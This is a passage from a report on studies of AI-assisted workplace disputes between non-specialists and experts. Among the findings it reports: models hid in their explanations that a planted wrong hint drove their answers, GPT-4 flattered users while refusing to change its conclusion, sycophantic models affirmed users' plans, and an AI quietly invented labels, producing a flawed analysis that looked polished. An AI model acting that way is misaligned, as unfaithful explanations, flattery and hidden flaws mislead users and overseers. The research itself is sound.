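IG's head of research also supplied the scoring chart, so a technologist who thought shorter articles were better lost marks under a standard he disagreed with. The number of readers each article attracted would have been a fairer test. In a workplace dispute, a challenger who fails by the specialist's standard may likewise be rejecting that standard.

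### Product ideas and business cases

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment at Procter and Gamble, the consumer goods company, on whether AI makes the work of technical and commercial staff more alike. In a one-day workshop, 776 of the company's professionals developed product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial employee, with or without a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models.

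Without AI, technical staff who worked alone tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, both groups proposed a mixture, with little difference between them. A person working alone with AI did about as well as a pair without it. With AI, employees who rarely worked on product development matched teams that included someone who regularly did.

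These results agree with the planning half of the IG experiment. A product proposal is a plan, and expert judges can score it without anyone making or selling the product. A marketer's proposal may combine chemistry and branding sensibly and still depend on an ingredient that separates on the shelf. The proposal experiment shows that an outsider with AI can bring a plausible technical idea to a meeting with the chemists, but it did not test who would be right if the chemists objected.

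An earlier experiment found that AI can improve people's work on some tasks and worsen it on others. It appeared as a working paper in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) reports that the 758 participants worked at Boston Consulting Group and that, on tasks GPT-4 could handle, those with below-average scores improved by 43% and the rest by 17%. On a task beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants with AI were less likely to get the right answer than those without. GPT-4 is now so old that the experiment can't show which tasks are too hard for current AI.

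*Verified, not generated* (2026) compares several such studies and finds a broader pattern that may outlast their individual results. AI brought weaker workers closer to stronger ones when it supplied expertise they lacked or when its output was reliably good. For example, novice customer-support agents gained most from an assistant that had learned from successful agents' conversations. AI widened gaps or did harm when users had to judge for themselves which output to accept. Someone who takes a chatbot's answer to the accountant usually has to make that judgment, as did the laypeople in Bean's medical trial.

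### A finished notebook with a hidden error

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft observed people making such decisions with a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They recruited 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering. Each person had 30 minutes for an assignment that the company had used to test applicants for a data-science job. The applicants had been given several days and had no AI. The participants used GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, in a mode in which the AI writes and runs code itself.

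The assignment was to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, and to present it in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and commentary. The data covered employees' working patterns but not who had left. Participants were told about this gap and asked to deal with it.

When someone just pasted in the instructions, the AI invented the missing column of leavers from the same data that it then used to predict who would leave. This is a form of *label leakage*, in which the information given to a model already contains the answer (the label) that it is supposed to predict.

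Suppose that the AI decides that anyone who spends more than 20 hours a week in meetings counts as having left. It then trains a model to predict who "left" from their meeting hours:

| Employee | Weekly hours in meetings | Invented label | Model's prediction | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | Left | Left | Stayed |
| B | 24 | Left | Left | Left |
| C | 22 | Left | Left | Stayed |
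| D | 15 | Stayed | Stayed | Left |
| E | 11 | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |
| F | 8 | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |

The model learns the 20-hour rule that the AI used to invent the labels, so it matches the label for all six employees and its accuracy in the notebook is 100%. The last column, which is missing from the data, shows that the model is right about only three of the six, no better than a coin toss. Testing the model on people it has not seen, the usual safeguard, would not help here because the AI would have labelled those people by the same rule.

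In the study, 15 of the 20 participants trained a model, and 11 of those 15 had label leakage in their notebooks without noticing it. Ma and colleagues divided participants into experts and novices by their self-rated experience and confidence in data science. Among those who trained a model, seven of nine novices and four of six experts had leakage. Only two of the 20 participants noticed or deliberately avoided leakage, and both were data scientists.

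The novices' notebooks scored about 15 percentage points higher than the experts' on completeness, measured against the four things the assignment asked for. After the session, the researchers questioned participants about their own work, such as what the model predicted and which data it used. Experts averaged 51% on these questions and novices 22%. Two designers who handed in fully complete notebooks scored zero on the questions. One of them had sent the AI only two messages, the second asking whether the prototype included everything required. It did, but that didn't establish whether the prototype was valid.

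Participants who trusted AI more before the experiment were more confident in their notebooks, but their notebooks were no better. Someone settling a dispute who takes a challenger's confidence as a sign of quality could therefore be misled, even when the challenger is sincere.

Twenty people from one company are too few to establish how much expertise helps, and Ma and colleagues present the study as a source of hypotheses. They also chose a task on which the AI was known to go wrong, and the 30-minute limit left little time for checking, so the 11 notebooks cannot be used to estimate how much AI-assisted work is invalid. The notebooks do show that a capable recent model can produce a polished analysis with a flaw that invalidates it, and that people who work with data every day can miss that flaw.

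### What specialists know that a model is not told

The instructions did mention the missing list of leavers, but in an office, a model may lack facts that nobody thought to mention. Even with all the facts, it may fail to identify which matter most. *EuroExec*, a test of advice on business decisions in Europe, covers this second problem.

For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experienced professionals wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on in finance, marketing, general business and product management. Each question described a realistic situation in about 200 words and came with a checklist of 5 to 10 things that a good answer should include. The checklist for a decision about staff in Germany, for example, might include a step involving the works council, which represents employees. Each question contained all the facts needed, and the models had no files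 or search tools.

Two experts graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. They counted a question as solved if the answer averaged at least 3 out of 5 for general quality and met at least 60% of the checklist. Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the questions, GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%, and the other four models solved between 18% and 34%. For 33 of the questions, the people who set them also wrote answers, which reached 92.4%.

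The human score is inflated because the experts answered their own questions and knew what was on the checklist. Arnal and colleagues, who work at Sovrano AI, also had the experts rewrite questions until the answers from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist. This took about 30 attempts on average, so the final set contains questions that are unusually hard for models.

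The experts scored only slightly higher than Fable 5 on general quality, averaging 4.33 to its 4.14, but they met 94.9% of the checklist points while Fable 5 met 61.9%. Fable 5's averages cover all 413 questions, not just the 33. A reader without the checklist would probably have found Fable 5's answers nearly as good as the experts', and would not have seen which points were missing.

The models did comparatively well on local rules and customs, such as German employment law, and worst on reasoning. This suggests that a manager is more likely to get the right rule from a chatbot than sound advice on what to do. However, the graders agreed only modestly on how to rank the answers, so some of the points that a model missed may have reflected only one expert's preference.

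At work, the user also has to supply the facts. For *Context Collapse* (2026), Moss, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals who often use AI in their jobs, including an accountant, a pharmacist and two doctors. The interviews provide useful examples of what goes wrong, but they cannot show how often AI fails.

Models sometimes mix up situations that a specialist would keep apart, which Moss and colleagues call *context collapse*. A radiologist asked about a middle-aged man and got suggestions that applied to children. A research analyst who wanted the names of doctors in Canadian nuclear medicine kept getting physicists, because they are also called "doctor". Both users spotted the problem at once because they knew the subject, but a manager who asks about a contractor and receives the rules for employees might not notice the mistake.

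Models can also keep using information after it stops being relevant, which Moss and colleagues call *context rot*. A biologist had told ChatGPT that a technique could be the best choice for an experiment. When he later asked for alternatives, it "keeps telling you this is the best", apparently because of his earlier comment. A challenger whose chatbot has stored their earlier complaints about the accountant could mistake their own opinion for independent support.

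Access to company documents solves only part of this. Moss and colleagues point out that when a database holds two versions of a document, the newer one is usually right but not always. Suppose HR replaced the leave policy in June but let existing employees keep the old terms. One of those employees asks a chatbot about leave. It quotes the new policy accurately, but the answer is wrong for that employee. The HR officer knows about the exception because they answered questions about it all summer.

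The missing fact can instead favour the challenger. For example, HR may not know that a former manager granted the employee extra leave by email. It is worth asking both sides which documents and promises they relied on before deciding whose reasoning is better.

### When an outsider can match the specialist, and when nobody sees the fault

An outsider with AI has the best chance of matching a specialist on work that a reader can judge just by reading it. A marketing manager could use a chatbot to list ways of structuring a bonus scheme, and the finance team could quickly discard the bad ones. The manager might think of something finance had missed. People from a neighbouring field can probably also do the work itself, as IG's marketing specialists did, because they can tell a good draft from a bad one.

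The danger is greater when the fault is in the method used to produce the result. Suppose the manager returns with a spreadsheet showing that the best salespeople all receive bonuses, and concludes that bonuses improve sales. If the spreadsheet defines "best" partly by bonus size, the argument is as circular as the model of employees who leave. Both the manager, who did not write the formula, and the chief executive, who will see only the chart, could miss the error.

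Ma and colleagues tested how well people find such faults in finished work by asking the same 20 participants to criticise, without AI, a flawed notebook about how employees used an AI assistant. Most participants found faults that were visible in the wording. For example, 70% objected that the analysis had left out employees who did not use the assistant. But almost nobody found faults that required comparing the text with the numbers. The notebook reported correlations of around −0.005, which is practically zero, and then explained what a negative correlation would mean. No participant pointed out that there was no relationship to explain, and a chief executive reading a report quickly is unlikely to do better.

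Asking another AI to check the work is sensible but may not be enough. Ma and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra to propose scores for each of the 20 notebooks on eight points, and human graders then corrected 15 of the 160 scores. Most of the corrections concerned whether the predictive model was valid, so the AI grader was wrong on that point for at least 8 notebooks, in some cases because it had missed the leakage.

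Whoever has to decide can still ask the person who brought the analysis to explain it. Only one of ten novices could say which data their own model used, compared with four of seven experts. Anyone can ask where the list of people who left came from, and understanding the answer takes no training. In the spreadsheet dispute, the equivalent question is how "best salespeople" is defined.

The specialist should face the same questions. Three of the eight experts in the study scored zero on understanding their own notebooks. One of them, a senior data scientist, had handed the work to several AI agents and run out of time before reading their output.

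## Experiments on whom people believe when AI and a specialist disagree

Nobody in the office experiments had to choose between a specialist's answer and an AI's, but a medical experiment came closer to testing that choice. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 American adults to imagine getting the results of a lung cancer scan. In some versions of the scenario, the radiologist and an AI disagreed about what the scan showed.

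### When a radiologist and an AI read a scan differently

Participants saw the results in a medical record and in a transcript of a follow-up conversation. The lower-risk reading was a 7 mm nodule with a 1–2% chance of cancer, which called for another scan in six months. The higher-risk reading was a 9 mm nodule with a 5–15% chance of cancer, which called for a different kind of scan immediately. The researchers randomly gave each person one of four versions, then asked which scan they would choose and what they thought of the radiologist:

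| Recommendations in the story | Agreement with the radiologist (1–6) | Rating of the radiologist (1–10) | Chose what the radiologist recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist: wait (no AI) | 4.57 | 7.45 | 63.0% |
| Radiologist and AI: wait | 4.55 | 7.55 | 63.3% |
| Radiologist: wait. AI: scan now | 4.01 | 6.82 | 47.9% |
| Radiologist: scan now. AI: wait | 4.63 | 7.58 | 64.5% |

The radiologist lost support only when recommending less testing than the AI. The AI's agreement did not measurably help.

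The AI changed fewer choices than the 47.9% suggests. With no AI in the story, 37% of people chose the immediate scan against the radiologist's advice, compared with 52% when the AI recommended the scan. The disagreement therefore changed about 15 choices in 100, and most people who went against the radiologist would probably have done so anyway.

Those 15 people did not necessarily trust the AI more than the radiologist. Someone who gave the two readings equal weight and took the middle of each range would put the chance of cancer at about 6%, which is within the range for which the AI recommended an immediate scan.

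The last row is harder to interpret, because no version had a radiologist recommending an immediate scan without an AI. Many people may simply have liked that recommendation, which could hide any harm from the AI's disagreement. Madanay and colleagues classed 40% of participants as "maximizers", who generally want more medical care, and 19% as "minimizers", who want less. Compared with people in between, maximizers agreed more with the radiologist who recommended more testing than the AI, and minimizers agreed less.

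If the pattern carries over to offices, an accountant who calls a deduction safe will lose some credibility when a chatbot flags a risk, while one who is more cautious than the chatbot will not. That inference is shaky, partly because a sales director who wants the deduction has a reason to prefer the less cautious answer. The AI in the story was also part of the clinic's report, which probably gave it more standing than a chatbot on a patient's phone. Nobody in the experiment had a real scan, and the story did not reveal who was right.

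A field experiment at a large shrimp farm in China could provide better evidence. According to the registry entry for *LLMs, Compliance, and Decision-Making in Organizations*, workers receive AI recommendations about when to harvest, which sometimes conflict with their managers' orders. Some workers can also ask a chatbot to explain the recommendations. The researchers plan to use daily data from each pond to see whom the workers follow and how the business performs. The entry gives no results and lists an end date of November 1, 2026.

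### Whether laypeople can tell a good answer from a bad one

Madanay's participants had little information beyond two short recommendations. A person with a chatbot's full answer can also judge how well it is argued, if they know enough to do so.

For *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues collected answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 medical questions that people had posted on Reddit. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, rating ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and complete and the least likely to cause harm. The laypeople rated all three models about equally for trustworthiness, ease of understanding and practical usefulness. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate tended to be the ones laypeople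 found harder to understand.

The experiment included only ten laypeople, with an average age of about 25, which is too few for a firm conclusion, and it didn't ask them to judge accuracy. The physicians flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of the answers, so the laypeople were mostly comparing good answers with slightly better ones. This doesn't show that they would have trusted a seriously wrong answer. Jones and colleagues' experiments with a consistently wrong assistant are better evidence for that.

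A layperson who cannot check an answer may look at the explanation instead, but the explanation can also mislead. In another part of their study, Afolabi and colleagues gave the same models 100 medical exam questions and added a hint such as "The correct answer is option B". When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted option 74–85% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 86–92% to 15–27%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases.

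A manager who tells a chatbot that an expense is surely deductible may likewise get a tidy argument for deducting it, with no sign that the remark led to that conclusion. However, the hints were blunter than most people's prompts, and the models date from 2025.

The style of an answer also affects how much people trust it. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) gave 285 American adults advice on personal finance problems. Each piece of advice came in three versions with the same facts, figures, reasoning and recommendation. One was neutral and analytical, like a typical AI answer, another had the structured style of a financial planner, and the third read like a post on an online forum.

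The planner's style scored better than the AI's on nine of ten measures. Although both versions gave the same advice, people thought the AI-style version was more likely to mislead a reader who knew little about finance. The differences were small to moderate, between 0.20 and 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). The difference in willingness to rely on the advice was 0.23 standard deviations. If those ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating of the planner's version would be higher than a random rating of the AI's version about 56% of the time.

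Kapadia and colleagues also varied the label, showing some participants the correct source, some a false one and some none. Correct labels made little difference, since people already reacted to the style. But AI-style advice with a planner's label scored 0.47 standard deviations higher for overall quality than the same advice with no label. The researchers treat that comparison as descriptive rather than firm evidence of cause and effect.

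This suggests that a manager in a dispute could make a chatbot's answer more persuasive, but no more accurate, by asking for it in the style of an accountant or implying that an accountant wrote it. People may also believe a wrong answer that is pleasant to read over a specialist's correct but dense memo.

### Whether AI raises confidence more than accuracy

Psychologists worried that search engines made people overestimate their own knowledge before they had the same worry about AI. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil asked some people to look up answers online to questions such as how a zipper works, and others to answer without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated things, such as why cloudy nights are warmer. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, even in versions of the experiment where the search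 had turned up nothing useful. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for knowledge of their own.

They measured how well people thought they could explain things, not how well they could. Searching also doesn't always make people more confident in a particular answer. Levine and Mehrotra found that people's average confidence in a diagnosis was the same before and after a web search.

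In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as forecasting the stock market or deciding how much money to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without help, to chat first with an ordinary AI model, or to chat first with a version instructed to be more sycophantic.

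On tasks with a correct answer, chatting with the ordinary model improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. People also became more confident that they had made the best decision, both on these tasks and on those that depended on personal preference. Some of the added confidence was justified, since accuracy also improved. It is hard to say whether confidence rose too much, because gains in confidence and accuracy can't be compared directly unless people state their chance of being right.

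Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison group had no adviser. A manager who already has an accountant's memo might gain less accuracy from a chatbot, or lose some, but gain just as much confidence.

People who consider themselves experts may ignore an AI's good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. The advice was always sound, but participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Those who rated their own expertise highly accepted the advice less and less as the experiment went on.

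For another group, the AI withheld advice on some decisions and told people it would. People who rated themselves as experts then accepted more of the advice they did get, while those who rated their expertise as low tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgment. Less frequent advice reduces that effort for experts, but novices lose help they wanted.

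An accountant who receives a chatbot printout every week may similarly stop reading the printouts carefully, including the one that is right. A manager who brings only the strongest objection would probably get a better hearing. This is an inference, because the experiment studied people who thought they knew about money and did not require professional training.

### Whether flattery hardens people's positions

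Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic models leave people more certain they are right, which suggests that flattery makes a dispute harder to settle. Conlon and Schwardmann object that this research compared a model prompted to be sycophantic with one prompted to be the opposite, so it could not show whether using a chatbot is worse than deciding without one.

Rathje and colleagues found that standard models did not change people's attitudes on four polarised political issues, though more sycophantic versions sometimes did. Using a classic reasoning puzzle, Batista and Griffiths found that AI may strengthen confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes.

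Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether AI pushed people with opposite leanings further apart. Suppose that, without AI, people who lean toward generosity give a stranger $60 on average and people who lean the other way give $20, a gap of $40. If the averages after a chat with AI are $55 and $25, the gap has shrunk to $30 and choices have converged, whereas averages of $65 and $15 would widen the gap to $50 and mean that choices have diverged.

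Across the 30 tasks, the ordinary model made choices converge by 0.22 standard deviations. Convergence was at least marginally significant in ten tasks. Only one task showed divergence at that level, which is no more than chance would produce. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann had asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected divergence and only 10.0% expected convergence as large as what happened.

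The model was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Still, about 38% of the arguments that took a side went against the user, and some of them were probably new to that person. Convergence was larger when the model gave more facts and a greater share of opposing arguments.

The deliberately sycophantic version produced less convergence, but it did not push people further apart than having no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to users expecting some flattery and allowing for it. Someone whose friend praises every plan learns to ignore the praise and listen for the rare objection. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, which supports this explanation, although frequent users may also differ in other ways.

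The researchers also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary model in the experiment, and newer ones were no worse than older ones. The result therefore probably does not depend on an unusually blunt chatbot.

This is the best evidence so far against the idea that an ordinary chatbot makes people more extreme by default. It is weaker evidence about disputes, because participants had stated their leaning only moments earlier and lost nothing by changing their minds. A manager who has already told the board that the accountant is wrong, by contrast, would have to back down in public. Participants also had no reason to keep asking until they got the reply they wanted, as Kim did at Krafton. By the earlier calculation, an endorsement obtained through repeated one-sided prompts is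 worth almost nothing, and it is unclear how well people allow for that when they wrote the prompts themselves.

In November 2026, Maier, Wong and colleagues reported an experiment that distinguished between liking an adviser and acting on the advice (*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*). Participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody.

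People rated ChatGPT as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by nearly a full standard deviation. It affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and chance could explain these differences. The figures are compatible with ChatGPT lowering donations by as much as £10, so the experiment does not rule out a modest effect.

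The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, who wrote an average of 65 words, compared with ChatGPT's 525. More than a third of the people they advised didn't believe their adviser was human. The high ratings for ChatGPT therefore don't conflict with Kapadia's finding that people prefer advice in the style of a financial planner, and they don't show that people would prefer ChatGPT to an accountant.

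When the researchers put the donation decision to ChatGPT directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount to a participant, the average was only £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think it accommodated the user's perspective. When a manager says that "ChatGPT recommends" a course of action, the recommendation may therefore be a compromise between the model's usual answer and the manager's own preference.

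### What happens when a user questions the answer

An employee might question a chatbot's answer before using it to challenge a specialist. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees questioned GPT-4's answers. They were analysing a fictional company's clothing brands to recommend one for investment. Kate Kellogg of MIT and her colleagues logged all 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies.

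When a consultant asked for clarification or justification, GPT-4 first gave more statistics and arguments for its original recommendation. If the consultant kept pushing, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort and openness, but did not change its conclusion. In response to further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the consultant. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion, then pointed out that the consultant had provided no financial data.

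An AI assistant can flatter a user and stick to its original answer in the same reply. "You are correct in your assessment" sounds like a concession, but the recommendation that follows may be the same as before. Someone checking whether the answer changed should compare the old and new conclusions and ignore any apology or praise.

At Krafton, by contrast, ChatGPT gave way when Kim pressed it. One possible reason is that Kim made clear what he wanted, while the consultants were asking whether an answer was right. In both cases, the model's reply is weak evidence of whether its original answer was right. If a model defended 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, a defence would multiply the odds that an answer was right by 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. An answer with a 70% chance of being right before the user questioned it would have a 72% chance after the model defended it.

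GPT-4 is now very old, and newer models may correct themselves more readily. The study also had no comparison group that checked the answers another way. The researchers' classification describes how GPT-4 argued but doesn't show how many consultants it misled.

Their main advice, to check facts outside the chat, is still sensible for newer models. They also recommend asking for neutral, academic replies and using a separate AI to criticise the first one's output. But the research on correlated errors found that a second model may share the first one's mistakes, so a manager would do better to read the tax rule or ask the accountant which part of the AI's answer is wrong.

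### What admitting to AI use does to a person's credibility

At work, a chatbot's answer usually reaches the decision-maker through a person, who may lose credibility by using it. Samuel Meyers, Roman Briker and Yochanan Bigman tested this in six studies published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026. Five were economic games in which participants decided whether to trust someone else, with real money at stake. The first two had 392 and 601 participants. The sixth was a field study in which academic supervisors evaluated their graduate students' real work, according to Blizovsky's report for the Israeli science site Hayadan (2026).

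*Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants acting as supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They knew whether the employee had used AI, but they were not judging the quality of the work. They trusted the report 68% of the time when the employee had not used AI and 24% of the time when the employee had.

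Other experiments had similar results. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in which people trusted others less for admitting they had used AI. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), 1,026 engineers reviewed the same code and were told that another engineer had written it either with or without AI. Those who believed the engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

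The 9% lower rating and the fall from 68% to 24% are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. But the engineers could read the code, while the supervisors in the game had to decide without assessing the work. It seems plausible that people rely less on a general suspicion of AI users when they can inspect the work. If so, a challenger who admits to using AI should show whoever is deciding the rule, the facts and the steps of the argument.

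The suspicion is partly about the person who used AI. Jessica Reif and colleagues ran four experiments with more than 4,400 people, according to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*. A poster on the project by Reif (2024) explains that AI reduces the effort and ability needed to get a result, so observers infer that its users lack competence and motivation. An employee who brings HR a chatbot's answer about leave policy may therefore look lazy as well as wrong. That would be unfair to someone who spent hours checking the answer, and the policy may still support them.

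The AI user did not contradict a specialist in any of these experiments. The penalty could be larger in a dispute, because the person deciding has someone more credible to believe. It could be smaller if that person already doubts the specialist. Madanay and colleagues found that an AI's disagreement can reduce confidence in a specialist even without a human challenger.

A chief executive can overrule an accountant without having the accountant's trust, so the penalty mostly affects challengers who have to persuade someone. Bosses may still lose goodwill. In a survey of 1,100 American professionals reported by HR Dive, more than 80% considered supervisors sincere if they used AI only lightly to write messages, but only 40–52% did if supervisors relied on it heavily. The survey covered ordinary workplace messages, but staff may react similarly to a boss who answers an expert's objection with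 pasted AI text.

### Why a challenger might hide it

If people lose so much trust by admitting to AI use, they have a reason not to mention it. In economic games run by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), people became less trusting and less cooperative when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding for their partner, but not when they were unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI. A challenger who rewrites a chatbot's argument in their own words may benefit from the same uncertainty.

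People who hide their AI use and are later exposed by others lose even more trust than those who disclose it, according to *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, an article on AM 590 The Answer by the researchers behind the 13 experiments.

A rough calculation shows why some people would risk hiding their AI use. Suppose a decider trusts 68% of reports when unaware of any AI use, 24% when the person admits it, and none after discovering that the person hid it. For a single report, hiding AI use wins more trust on average as long as the chance of discovery is below 65%. If the chance is 10% for each report, someone who always hides it will, on average, have more reports trusted in total than someone who always admits it until about the 24th report, and fewer after that. The numbers are illustrative and apply one game's results to a whole career, but they suggest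 that the threat of exposure alone will not persuade most people to be open.

Hiding the use of AI also deprives the decision-maker of useful information. A chief executive who doesn't know that several colleagues asked the same model cannot discount their matching objections. The specialist cannot ask to see the prompt, which might show that a fact was left out. And if the challenger does not understand the argument, the specialist may waste an hour answering points that nobody present can defend.

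Company policy may affect how much trust people lose by disclosing that they use AI. Blizovsky reports that Meyers and colleagues found a trust penalty even where the organisation allowed AI, but that it was smaller and no longer statistically significant where the organisation explicitly encouraged it. Tangermann instead writes that the penalty persists in workplaces that encourage AI. Blizovsky's account is more specific about the policies the researchers compared and includes a chart from Bigman, so it is probably more reliable on this point. But a result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a real penalty, so employees at companies that encourage AI may still lose trust by admitting they use it.

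## Lawsuits, grievances and client disputes prepared with AI

Courts are one of the few places that record the results when laypeople with chatbots argue against specialists. Anyone in the United States can bring a federal lawsuit without a lawyer. In these cases, the self-represented plaintiff is the challenger, the opposing lawyer is usually the specialist, and the judge is the decider. Case records don't show who used AI, so researchers estimate AI use from the number of lawsuits and the wording of the documents.

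### The rise in lawsuits without a lawyer

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11% of cases had a party without a lawyer. The share rose to 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025. There were 41,490 such cases in 2025, up from an average of 23,210 a year through 2022. The number of cases with lawyers hardly changed, so there is little sign that people were replacing their lawyers with chatbots.

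Nearly all of the growth in self-representation came from plaintiffs. It was largest in the kinds of cases where many people already represented themselves, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination. Much of the early work in these cases is writing a clear account of what happened, which a chatbot can help with. In fields that need sustained expertise, such as patents, the self-represented share barely changed.

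A court's docket lists everything that happens in a case, including motions, replies, hearings and orders. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI, mostly because there were more of these cases. The average number of entries per self-represented case rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. The average for cases with lawyers rose 23%, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

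The results of self-represented cases changed much less:

| How cases ended within 180 days | Before AI | Since AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party won | under 1% | under 1% |

Most self-represented people are plaintiffs, for whom a dismissal is also a defeat. Dismissals and losses together fell only from about 79% to 76%, but the number of settlements more than doubled, from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900. Some of the plaintiffs who settled presumably got money or another concession, which a count of courtroom wins would not include. The table also leaves out every case that lasted longer than 180 days, including any that plaintiffs won.

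### How the researchers detected AI text

Shah and Levy ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, on 1,600 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit), 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged then rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the true figure for early 2026 could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%.

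The 18% figure does not measure how many self-represented people use AI, because the sample also includes lawyers' complaints and comes from a public archive that holds too few complaints from self-represented people. The detector also misses plaintiffs who planned a case with ChatGPT and then wrote the complaint themselves.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) used a different method on 12,842 complaints, all from self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights cases and a group called "other statutory". Cohen-Sasson ranked each complaint on three features of AI prose: sentences of more even length, more of the words that chatbots overuse, and a more varied vocabulary. The paper flagged complaints whose average rank was above the 75th percentile.

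Some people write like this without AI, so the method also flags some complaints from before ChatGPT. Cohen-Sasson subtracted the pre-ChatGPT rate and found an increase of 13.9 percentage points among complaints not written on a standard court form. Because a flag shows only that a complaint reads like AI text, the method flags some plaintiffs who wrote every word themselves and misses some who had AI help.

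The flagged complaints looked more professional, typically with 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 in the unflagged ones. But judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered (47.8% compared with 39.0%).

### Why one paper finds wins of 6% and the other under 1%

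Cohen-Sasson also reports that plaintiffs won 6.4% of flagged cases and 8.4% of unflagged ones, while Shah and Levy put wins at under 1%. The figures differ mainly because Shah and Levy count wins as a share of all the cases they could classify, including dismissals and settlements, whereas Cohen-Sasson counts them as a share of the few cases in which the records show a clear judgment for one side.

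The numbers of cases behind Cohen-Sasson's percentages make it possible to calculate both versions:

| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that ended | 406 | 1,911 |
| Cases with a clear judgment | 47 | 333 |
| Plaintiff won | 3 | 28 |
| Wins as a share of clear judgments | 6.4% | 8.4% |
| Wins as a share of all cases that ended | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The two papers roughly agree on the second measure. They would differ somewhat anyway, because Shah and Levy cover all kinds of civil cases and stop counting after 180 days.

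The table also shows that the flagged group had only three wins, so the difference between the 6.4% and 8.4% win rates is weak evidence. A fourth win would have raised the group's rate to 8.5% and reversed the result. Cohen-Sasson therefore concludes that the data show neither an advantage nor a disadvantage in wins. The higher dismissal rate deserves more weight than the difference in wins.

### Why a dismissal does not prove the plaintiff wrong

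Judges dismiss cases for many reasons besides a bad argument. Cohen-Sasson's figure includes people who stopped pursuing their case and people who sued in a court that had no power to hear it. An employee could be right that a company discriminated and still lose by missing a deadline.

In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, defence lawyer James Tyminski describes a self-represented woman who sued his firm's client and filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he thinks she drafted with AI. The court struck out most of them and then threw out the case. Tyminski believes that with a lawyer "she would have recovered something". Lawyers have an interest in telling people to hire lawyers, but his view is more credible because lawyers rarely volunteer that the person suing their client had a viable claim.

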